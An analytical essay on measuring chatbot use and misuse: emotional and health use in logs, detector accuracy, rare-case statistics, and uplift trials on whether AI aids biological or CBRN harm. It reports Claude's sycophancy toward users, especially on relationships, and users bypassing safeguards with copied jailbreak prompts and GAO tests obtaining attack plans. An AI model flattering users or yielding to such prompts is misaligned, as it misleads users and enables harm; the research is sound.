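Estimates of how often people use general chatbots for sensitive matters differ by a factor of more than ten, mostly because researchers count different things. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 47% of survey respondents had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice and 27% for mental health support. These figures are shares of people, so someone who asked once counts as much as someone who asks every night.

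Shares of conversations are lower. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donated histories, health and wellness accounted for 10% of conversations in India and 17% in Brazil. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from the same four countries and found that 21% revealed something about health, which could be as mild as a workout log. About 16% of those, or 3.4% of all conversations, concerned acute symptoms such as pain or a rash.

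Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the narrowest count, covering only people who asked what they personally should do. It sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. People asked for this kind of guidance in about 6% of those conversations. Of these requests, 27% concerned health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% money, so health guidance made up about 1.6% of the filtered sample. That figure excludes people who asked what a symptom means and then decided for themselves what to do, though they may have relied on the answer just as much.

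A small percentage of messages can also be a large number. Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, but at the June 2025 rate of 2.6 billion messages a day, that would be about 50 million daily. They contrast their figure with an estimate by the writer Marc Zao-Sanders that therapy and companionship are the leading uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and people are probably more likely to post about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that shortened an email.

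However, the 1.9% probably understates emotional use, because each message gets only one topic. One of the two researchers on the donated histories read 400 conversations in which users mainly expressed themselves, and hardly any consisted only of feelings. One user in India described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. Another user listed symptoms, then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. A classifier has to file the second conversation under either health or feelings, although it involves both.

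Expressive use also grew as people got used to the product. Among 449 donors with long histories, the share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, and it rose for 81% of these donors. Expressive use reached about a fifth of conversations in each country. In OpenAI's study, the figure was 11% of messages, but the two aren't comparable because OpenAI used "expressing" for whatever was neither a question nor a task, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella defined it as sharing emotions, statements or reflections and labelled whole conversations.

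Much of this use is unintended. Anthropic states that Claude is not designed to give medical guidance or professional care, yet its researchers found people asking about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit-card debt. Some told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. It is harder to tell whether they relied on it too much. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned another source of support, such as family or a doctor, but the rest may have had support and not mentioned it.

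### What the tests assume

The standard ways of testing a chatbot are poorly suited to these uses. Chatterji and colleagues name two: benchmarks, and comparisons in which people pick the better of two replies. If a woman asks whether to leave her husband, there is no answer key for scoring the reply. She may also prefer the reply that takes her side, and siding with the user is one of the things a safety test should catch. Zhao and colleagues used MT-bench to score a model they had trained on WildChat. The subjects they list for the test include writing, role play, coding and mathematics, but nothing resembling personal advice.

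Logs can show where such tests are missing. Anthropic's guidance study used a model to look for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising users more than is warranted. It appeared in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users pushed back most often about relationships, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback, compared with 9% of those without. Anthropic then wrote artificial training conversations based on these patterns and tested its next models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. The sample was deliberately hard, so the result is little guide to the rate in ordinary use, and Anthropic can't separate the effect of the new training data from that of other changes between the models.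 In April 2026, it was still planning its tests for high-stakes questions about law, parenting, health and money.

Developers can misjudge malicious use in a similar way. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic worried about disinformation campaigns and the impersonation of candidates, and ran Clio on conversations about politics. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules also forbid.

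### Does emotional use do harm?

If someone talks to a chatbot about loneliness every evening, logs can't show whether the chatbot made them lonelier or whether lonely people talk to chatbots more. To address this, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in a joint OpenAI and MIT project, combined an automated analysis of ChatGPT conversations with a randomised trial. According to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's summary of the findings, a small subset of users accounts for most emotional use, but such use has measurable implications for well-being.

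The trial and the log analysis compensate for each other's weaknesses. A trial assigns treatments by chance, so people who were already lonely are spread roughly evenly between the groups. But a trial that recruits participants for a few weeks may include hardly any of the heavy users found in the logs. The concentration of use among these people also affects how to interpret the finding that 1.9% of messages are about relationships and reflection. If all users sent the same number of messages, that average could mean that everybody sends about two such messages in a hundred, or that one person in fifty sends nothing else. The second case is much more worrying, and distinguishing it from the first requires data that links messages to users.

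### Requests that break the rules

In WildChat, at least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic, but both flagged only 3.7%. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each detector missed many toxic messages. OpenAI's detector caught 46% of the messages that the other detector, Detoxify, flagged. If it also caught 46% of all toxic messages, the 6.05% it flagged implies a true rate of about 13%. This estimate assumes that there are no false alarms and that the detectors' misses are independent. If they tend to miss the same messages, the true rate is higher.

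Neither figure is a good measure of danger. Of the user messages that OpenAI's detector flagged, 88.5% were sexual, and a toxicity detector could miss a polite request for help with a poisoning. WildChat's visitors also had no account to lose, which probably attracted people whom ChatGPT would have refused or banned. OpenAI's detector flagged about half as large a share of user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M (3.1%), though that figure is based on only 1,000 examples.

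Some users tried to get round the model's safeguards with prompts copied from the internet. The seven most common prompts appeared about 9,800 times in WildChat but came from at most about 1,300 users. One was sent from 211 addresses, an average of 18 times each. When a few people repeat a behaviour many times, it can look widespread in a count of conversations but negligible in a count of users. The detectors flagged between 16% and 71% of the replies, depending on the prompt. The models date from 2023 and early 2024. Because most of the flagged content was sexual, these rates shouldn't be read as success rates for more dangerous requests.

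Researchers often remove conversations involving misuse from their data before analysing it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) studied how ordinary conversations go wrong, and its sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations excludes those tagged as adversarial or explicit. The exclusion makes sense for that purpose, but someone who came across the sample later could easily mistake the absence of misuse for a finding.

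Providers' own classifiers flag harmless conversations and miss worrying ones. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers wrongly flagged discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests for help with CVs, probably because CVs are full of personal details. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unrestricted role play on sensitive themes, and often missed translations of explicit text.

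Asking a model to describe the misuse introduces a different bias. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that a model will find a problem in every conversation unless the question lets it answer that there is none. The summaries also tend to reflect the worst interpretation of a conversation. So asking "what did the user do wrong?" will produce a much higher measured rate of misuse than asking "did the user do anything wrong?" about the same logs.

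### The arithmetic of rare cases

Even perfect classification leaves a limit on what a sample can rule out. Suppose a researcher checks *n* randomly chosen conversations and finds no case of some kind of misuse. If its true prevalence is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n*

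If a sample of 100,000 conversations contains no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. OpenAI's first Signals release used a sample of this size, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). If that rate applied to ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages in June 2025, about 79,000 messages a day could be misuse and the sample could still contain none. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) sets almost the same threshold, about 0.003%, for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour by a model.

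The bound is looser in practice. First, it assumes that the conversations are independent. The donated histories contain 202,590 conversations but come from only 1,252 people, and if a few people repeatedly misuse AI, the number of people matters more. Finding no misuse in the histories would then rule out only a prevalence above 0.24% of users, or about one in 400. Second, the bound assumes that the researcher recognises every case. If a detector catches only a share *s* of cases, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*s* × *n*). At the 31% rate of the role-play group, 100,000 conversations without a flag would still be consistent with misuse in almost 10 of every 100,000 conversations.

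False alarms cause the opposite problem. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 conversations are misuse, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It catches 9 of the 10. It also flags about 100 of the 99,990 harmless conversations. Of its 109 flags, 9 are right, or about 8%:

*share of flags that are right = caught cases ÷ (caught cases + false alarms) = 9 ÷ (9 + 100)*

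Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to one, so a detector that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand mostly raises false alarms. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.009%.

A precision of 8% may be good enough for an investigator, who can find 9 real cases by reading 109 conversations in an afternoon instead of reading 100,000. Automatically banning all 109 accounts would be unjust, and the same Dungeons & Dragons players might be wrongly flagged every time, because false alarms fall on particular kinds of conversation. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone.

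For anyone estimating prevalence, the false alarms are worse. The detector flags 109 conversations in 100,000, eleven times the true number of cases. A researcher can correct for this by subtracting the expected false alarms and dividing by the detection rate, but only if they know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If they believed it was 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the corrected estimate would fall below zero. Checking 10,000 harmless conversations by hand wouldn't measure the rate precisely enough. If 10 of them were false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.05% and 0.18%.

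Privacy protection makes rare behaviour even harder to see, because Clio leaves out groups of conversations below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. At that setting, a run on a million conversations would omit anything rarer than 5 in 100,000. Anthropic turns the minimum off for its safety investigations and can trace the results to individual accounts, so its investigators see more than its published studies can report. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

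### What the logs leave out

| Collection | Size | Period | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 1.04 million conversations | April 2023 to April 2024 | People using ChatGPT's own website |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | 202,590 conversations | December 2022 to February 2026 | People unwilling to share their history |
| OpenAI's 2025 study, main sample | About 1.1 million conversations, one message each | May 2024 to June 2025 | Business plans, under-18s, logged-out users, people who opted out of training, deleted chats, closed or banned accounts |
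| OpenAI's Signals, October 2026 | A sample of messages | July 2024 to September 2026 | Business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product |
| Anthropic's guidance study | About 639,000 conversations | March and April 2026 | Everything outside Claude.ai |

OpenAI's 2025 study excludes many of the people who matter most for understanding misuse, although its exclusions are sensible for economists who want to know what ordinary adults do. It leaves out banned accounts, and evidence about those comes mainly from providers' threat reports. A careful offender who hasn't been caught could also drop out of the sample by deleting a conversation or opting out of training. The study also excludes under-18s, which matters for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that its figures probably under-represent business and technical uses, which would include any misuse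 through automated coding tools.

Even a record of every conversation on the service would not reveal all misuse. Someone can split a task between several providers so that none sees enough to be suspicious, or run a downloadable model on their own computer, where no provider keeps a log. People with the most to hide have the strongest reasons to do this, so a low rate of misuse on ChatGPT or Claude may be partly because offenders have gone elsewhere.

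Logs are also poor evidence of intent. In one investigation using Clio, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, and each could have come from a small business owner. Only the pattern across accounts showed that the requests were part of coordinated abuse, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Several people may also share one account. Clio also revealed accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude, so the conversations under one name could have come from any number of unknown customers.

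Logs also don't record what users did after the conversation. Someone who asked about a medicine may have taken the wrong dose or checked with a pharmacist first, and a fraudster may never have sent the letter they drafted. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance, which might work for career advice but is unlikely to work for fraud.

### Who may see the logs

Almost nobody outside the companies can read a representative set of conversations, and few people inside do. OpenAI's researchers saw only the classifiers' labels. At Anthropic, a small group of authorised staff may read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. OpenAI lets anyone download and reuse the figures in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (2026) with attribution, but these are totals, so nobody can use them to check whether the classifier categorised a conversation correctly.

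Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's main complaint about providers' reports is that the companies choose the categories, OpenAI guesses users' gender from their first names, and outsiders can't re-analyse the results. They propose that researchers use topics drawn from each country's conversations alongside the providers' global categories. When they did this, they found that translation between Urdu and English was the largest single use in Pakistan, and that religious questions were prominent there and in Nigeria. Other researchers have obtained chat histories through European users' legal right to a copy of their data. Williams and colleagues suggest that outsiders instead use public collections such as WildChat to test new models.

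Anthropic began a third arrangement in February 2026. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote their own questions and tested them on WildChat. Anthropic then ran the questions on about 250,000 Claude conversations for each group. The researchers saw only descriptions and counts, never the conversations themselves. Anthropic could review their papers for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its rules, but otherwise had no say in what they published.

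Anthropic also checked every description before sharing it. It withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations. These percentages are not rates of misuse, because Anthropic shared most descriptions of misuse and withheld those that explained how users had got round its safeguards. This is a reasonable precaution, but an outside researcher would need that information to judge how well the safeguards work.

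Anthropic tested the privacy of the results by giving a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone from them. The team identified nobody, but linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. This will make users harder to identify, but will also hide more of the rare behaviour that researchers studying misuse look for.

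## Can a controlled trial show whether AI helps people do harm?

Logs record what people ask a chatbot for, but not how well they would have done without it. Covert tests have the same limitation. In spring 2026, staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, asked four live chatbots (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) for help planning attacks. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each one produced a viable plan in under 12 hours despite its safeguards. The tests show what a determined tester can get from a chatbot, but because GAO had no comparison group, they don't show whether the same tester would have done worse with a search engine.

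### The parts of an uplift trial

An uplift trial compares people who can use AI with a control group that can't. Everyone gets the same task, and the control group can usually still use the internet. Researchers assign AI access at random because people who chose it themselves might also be more motivated or skilled.

In a misuse trial, participants do a harmless proxy task that requires skills like an attacker's. Graders score the results without knowing who had access to AI, because a grader who expects AI to help might score its users generously. The participants do know whether they have access, because they can tell whether they are talking to a chatbot.

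A model's own test score can't replace a controlled trial. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions on a laboratory technique correctly. It adds little if people with a search engine already get 85% right. If they get only 10% right, the model could help a lot, but only if they ask the right questions and can act on the answers. In the Oxford medical trial, people using models that did very well alone still did worse at naming the condition than people who searched the web. Laboratory work adds the difficulty of carrying out the advice by hand. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark that scores models' plans for joining and copying DNA, acknowledges that it does not directly measure whether models improve laboratory results. It also allows only one message per task, whereas a scientist would go back to the model after a failed experiment.

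### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial that tested novices on real laboratory work. Its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the study as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

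The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied a biological subject. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet group, using a public source of random numbers so that others could check the assignment.

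Both groups could use search engines, textbooks and video sites. The AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The trial therefore gives evidence about the uplift term in the formula for added harm, but not about the share of people who get useful help despite safeguards.

Participants worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to pick supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. They submitted samples under secret identity codes, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before the graders saw them.

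Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the internet group's to AI raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

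The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025).

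The second comparison deserves some caution because it excludes people who dropped out, so chance alone no longer determines who is in each group. The researchers also tested four tasks separately, and four independent tests have a 19% chance of producing at least one result below the cut-off by luck. But the AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier and in fewer attempts, so AI probably did help with this task.

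Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones. A lead gained at the start can therefore carry through the rest without further help from AI. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

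After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. Pooling makes better use of the data when successes are scarce, but researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results can pick one that shows an effect, so this is weaker evidence than the registered outcome.

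The interval matters more than the estimate when calculating risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts a year, an uplift of 1.4 added less than one success. AI would prevent about half a success a year at the low end of the interval and add about three at the high end.

### The smallest effect the trial could detect

A trial's power is the chance that it finds a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. A standard approximation gives the number of people they need in each group:

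*n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* is the success rate without AI and *p₂* is the rate with it. The 1.645 allows a 5% risk of finding a benefit when there is none, and the 0.842 gives 80% power. With *p₁* at 6.6%, a threefold rise would make *p₂* 19.8%. The terms in the square brackets then add up to 0.2204, and the squared difference below them is 0.0174, so:

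*n = 6.19 × 0.2204 ÷ 0.0174 ≈ 78*

This is almost exactly the size of the groups in the trial. Smaller effects need far more people.

| Real effect of AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 19.8% | 78 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 250 |
| 1.4 times | 9.2% | about 1,300 |

So a trial of this size could reliably detect roughly a tripling of the success rate, but would usually miss a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated similar figures, with 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17.5%.

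The trial had so little power because the tasks were harder than expected. Its designers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. For those rates and 90% power, the same formula gives 72 people per group, so 153 people would have been enough. Biologists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) had expected 12% and 27%. Both groups of novices fell far short of these forecasts. Whatever the uplift was, few beginners completed the whole sequence in eight weeks, even with a stocked laboratory and the filters off.

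A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Detecting an uplift of 1.4 on the same outcome would take about 17 times as many participants, or 2,600 people. Most of the cost was fixed, according to the co-author, but spending on bench space and eight weeks' pay would rise with the number of participants. It is more practical to score partial progress or choose tasks that more people complete, because a given ratio can be detected with far fewer participants when the completion rate is near 50%. However, these measures are less closely connected to the outcome that matters, since success at a step such as maintaining a cell culture does not itself harm anyone.

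The METR article reports that the result still surprised most of the experts and superforecasters and led several to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* adds that their estimates converged after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. Forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The two numbers are consistent if about a quarter of the present risk comes from people whom AI would help that much, because 1 + 0.25 × (5 − 1) = 2. The rest might come from laboratory accidents, or from people whose success doesn't depend on a novice's skills.

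### Large gains on a screen

A second trial, published in February 2026, the same month as Active Site's, found a large benefit from AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices eight sets of computer-based questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Some participants could use several leading models, while the others had to search the web with AI summaries turned off.

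Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a factor of about 3.4. This is far more than the factor of 1.42 from the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues describe the rise as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one with and without AI.

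The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that experts had attempted. The experts couldn't use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is weaker evidence about knowledge than the scores suggest. On most tasks, the best model working alone scored higher than novices with AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, for example, the model scored 49% and the novices 25%. Many participants checked the models' answers, and in doing so they presumably changed some right answers to wrong ones.

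The design was weaker than Active Site's in some ways. The ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI instead of following a random order. A few people found some of the questions online, and the researchers stopped using one of the task sets early. These problems seem too small to explain a threefold difference that appeared on nearly every set.

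The choice of models doesn't explain why the two trials' results differ either, because both included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The difference in tasks is a better explanation. When a task ends with a typed answer, a novice can copy what the model writes, so the novice's score depends largely on how well the model would do alone. In a laboratory, the novice still has to notice when cells look unhealthy. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

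The trials also measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues scored separate tasks, while Active Site's main measure required success at three in a row. Suppose a project has four independent steps. Without AI, people succeed at each of the first three 80% of the time and at the fourth only 10% of the time. If AI raises each of the first three to 90% but doesn't help with the fourth, the share who finish goes from 0.8³ × 0.1 = 5.1% to 0.9³ × 0.1 = 7.3%. Although three of the four steps have improved, the share who finish has risen by a factor of only 1.42, which a trial of 153 people would almost certainly miss. The 1.42 comes from made-up numbers and is unrelated to Active Site's estimate, but the example shows how both trials could be right.

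The length of the trial probably favoured Active Site's control group. Its members had up to 156 hours, unlimited attempts and plenty of videos, and more than half of them taught themselves cell culture. In the computer trial, the scores of people without AI hardly changed over time. AI may help most when there is little time to learn. The eight-week deadline could also have hidden a benefit of AI if people in the AI group were ahead but hadn't yet finished.

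One task in the computer trial supports the idea that uplift depends on what the control group has. For a long virology problem, the researchers gave all participants the published paper that contained the method. People without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%, a difference that chance could easily explain. AI seemingly added little once novices had the right paper. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

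Zhang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about safeguards than their data allow. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, and infer that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. But the figure measures how seldom people mentioned refusals while answering exam-style questions. Such questions may not trigger a filter, and the participants had no plan to conceal.

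### Trials and models since then

Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice held back Active Site's AI group. They reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio and the policy research institute RAND. They focused on molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA and copying the result, and on one choice within it that requires only a computer.

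In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, so the difficulty seemed to be in the hands-on work. But many people had requested several options, some right and some wrong. When Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what participants had used in their last attempt, they found that 27 had chosen a wrong option and another four had used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

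This reanalysis fits another of Hong and colleagues' results. The AI group did worse than the internet group at only one of the 22 steps, and that step was completing this same task. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

Their argument is plausible, but it concerns only the AI group, and uplift is the difference between the AI and internet groups. Participants in both groups had requested correct materials at similar rates, and nobody has reported how many people in the internet group then used the wrong ones. The 41% may also overstate practical skill, since people who choose materials well are probably more careful at the bench too. Better advice should raise the success rate of people who use AI, but a trial is still needed to show by how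 much.

The largest recent trial used written plans instead. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights of a model not yet on the market. The researchers gave 527 people with limited technical training fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group planned with the model from the start, another used only the internet, and a third began with the internet and revised their plans with the model the next day. Specialists scored the plans without knowing how participants had made them.

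Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. The model met this standard for radiological weapons but not for the other three kinds, and uplift was smallest for biological weapons. The developers then added safeguards, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

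The chemical results show why a trial needs a control group. Specialists rated 69% of the chemical plans made with AI as reflecting expert-level instruction, the highest share of the four areas and slightly above the 68% for radiological weapons. Yet only the radiological plans were materially better than those people made with the internet. Without a control group, the two areas would have seemed about equally worrying.

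Gupta and colleagues use a strict standard, counting a benefit only if it appears in both new and revised plans. They can therefore report "no material uplift" even when AI led to a real improvement, which is a worrying error for a safety test. The revision test, however, can overstate AI's benefit. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having another day to think. Requiring both kinds of improvement reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

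In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection reported a small trial of its model Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Novices wrote plans with help from either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, an open model that was already available, without knowing which one they had. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. This comparison tests whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available, but a trial that compares two AI models cannot show how much either one helps beyond what people can find on the internet.

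| Trial | Participants | Task | Control group's tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Internet | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and programming | Internet | Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with limited training | Written plans | Internet | Material uplift in one of four areas |
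| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small group of novices | Written plans | Another AI model | No significant difference |

The evidence about models has therefore advanced more than the evidence about the people using them. It is now harder to argue that novices pose little risk because chatbots give them bad advice, but none of the newer trials tested novices using 2026 models in a laboratory. Reflection says that its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

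### Weak points and their remedies

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed discussed 16 studies, seven of which dealt with worst-case misuse. They also suggested remedies for the problems they had met, but most of these remedies have drawbacks.

Attackers won't sign up for a misuse trial, so researchers recruit students or professionals, whose motives and persistence differ from an attacker's. Careful incentives and framing can narrow the gap. Gupta and colleagues, for example, gave each participant a page about the character they were to play. One interviewee suggested using staggered product launches, in which some customers get a new tool before others for reasons unrelated to skill. This works well for studying lawyers or programmers but is less promising for attackers, who are so rare that researchers could learn almost nothing from a few more or fewer in one region.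 Experts also disagree about whether novices or trained people pose the greater threat.

Every trial also has to leave things out. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real offender would have to obtain. An interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't "rule out all the other pathways that you didn't study". The proposed remedy is a shared library of tasks that several organisations can divide among themselves. Before a trial, researchers would ask domain experts how well each task represents the real activity and what a given result would imply. Paskov and colleagues see a risk that, with a shared library, everyone would study whatever is easiest to measure.

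Models can change in the middle of a study. One interviewee working on cybersecurity noticed that a model refused more requests after an update. Providers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version. Active Site instead gave its AI group new models as they came out, including GPT-5 on day 28. The comparison remained fair because the whole group got access at once, but the result applies to a changing set of models rather than any one of them.

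If a trial tested a fixed version of a model, that version would be out of date by the time the results appeared. The METR article counts four new leading models launched during the trial, and notes that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. It proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that companies run for each release. If a trial later revealed a problem, companies could tighten their safeguards, though the article acknowledges that this fails when a release cannot be undone.

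Keeping AI away from the control group is harder than keeping a new drug away from patients, since anyone with a phone can find a chatbot. Active Site supplied the computers and blocked AI sites on them, and only 4 of the 76 people in its internet group later admitted to occasional use of AI. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Other remedies include monitoring and an "amnesty", in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty. If a share *c* of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group, then:

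*measured uplift = true uplift ÷ [1 + c × (true uplift − 1)]*

If the true uplift is 3, cheating by 5% of the control group would lower the measured uplift only to 2.7, but cheating by half would lower it to 1.5. Paying people for success makes them try harder, as an attacker would, but also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff paid by the hour without bonuses, which reduced their temptation to cheat and perhaps also their effort.

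Even if researchers could perfectly enforce the control group's restrictions, they would still have to decide which tools it should have. A would-be offender in 2026 already has last year's chatbots, so a control group limited to web search exaggerates what a new model adds. But if researchers compare each new model only with the one before, they can miss a large change that happens in small steps, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. Five releases that each raised the success rate by a factor of 1.2 would together multiply it by about 2.5, and a trial of Active Site's size would probably not detect any single step. The interviewees want researchers to state which earlier tools they are comparing with and why. Including both a web-only group and a group with an older model would show how much the new model adds over each, though it would need more participants.

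Participants know which group they are in, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. Researchers can hide group assignments from graders and analysts, as Active Site did, but not from the people doing the task. Over the eight weeks, members of the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while members of the AI group became less convinced that it was helping. If either belief changed how hard people worked, the trial's results include that effect along with any effect of the AI's help.

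Users' growing skill may be the hardest problem to solve, because nobody can recruit people who already have years of practice with a new model. Researchers can train participants, record their experience and balance it across both groups. Active Site's four-hour course may have been too short. Forty per cent of its AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. But neither heavier use of AI nor uploading more images predicted success at cell culture, so more of the same practice might not have helped.

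What counts as skill in using AI also depends on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, people who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, because the models were right more often than the participants. But in the laboratory trial, someone who trusted the model's choice of DNA could spend weeks on an assembly that could never have worked.

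## What do records of detected malicious use show?

AI companies sometimes publish threat reports describing what customers they banned for malicious use had done. Unlike uplift trials, where participants only play the part of attackers, these reports include requests from people who meant to do harm. But they cover only people whom a company caught and chose to write about, which affects how to interpret almost every figure in them.

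### How a case reaches a threat report

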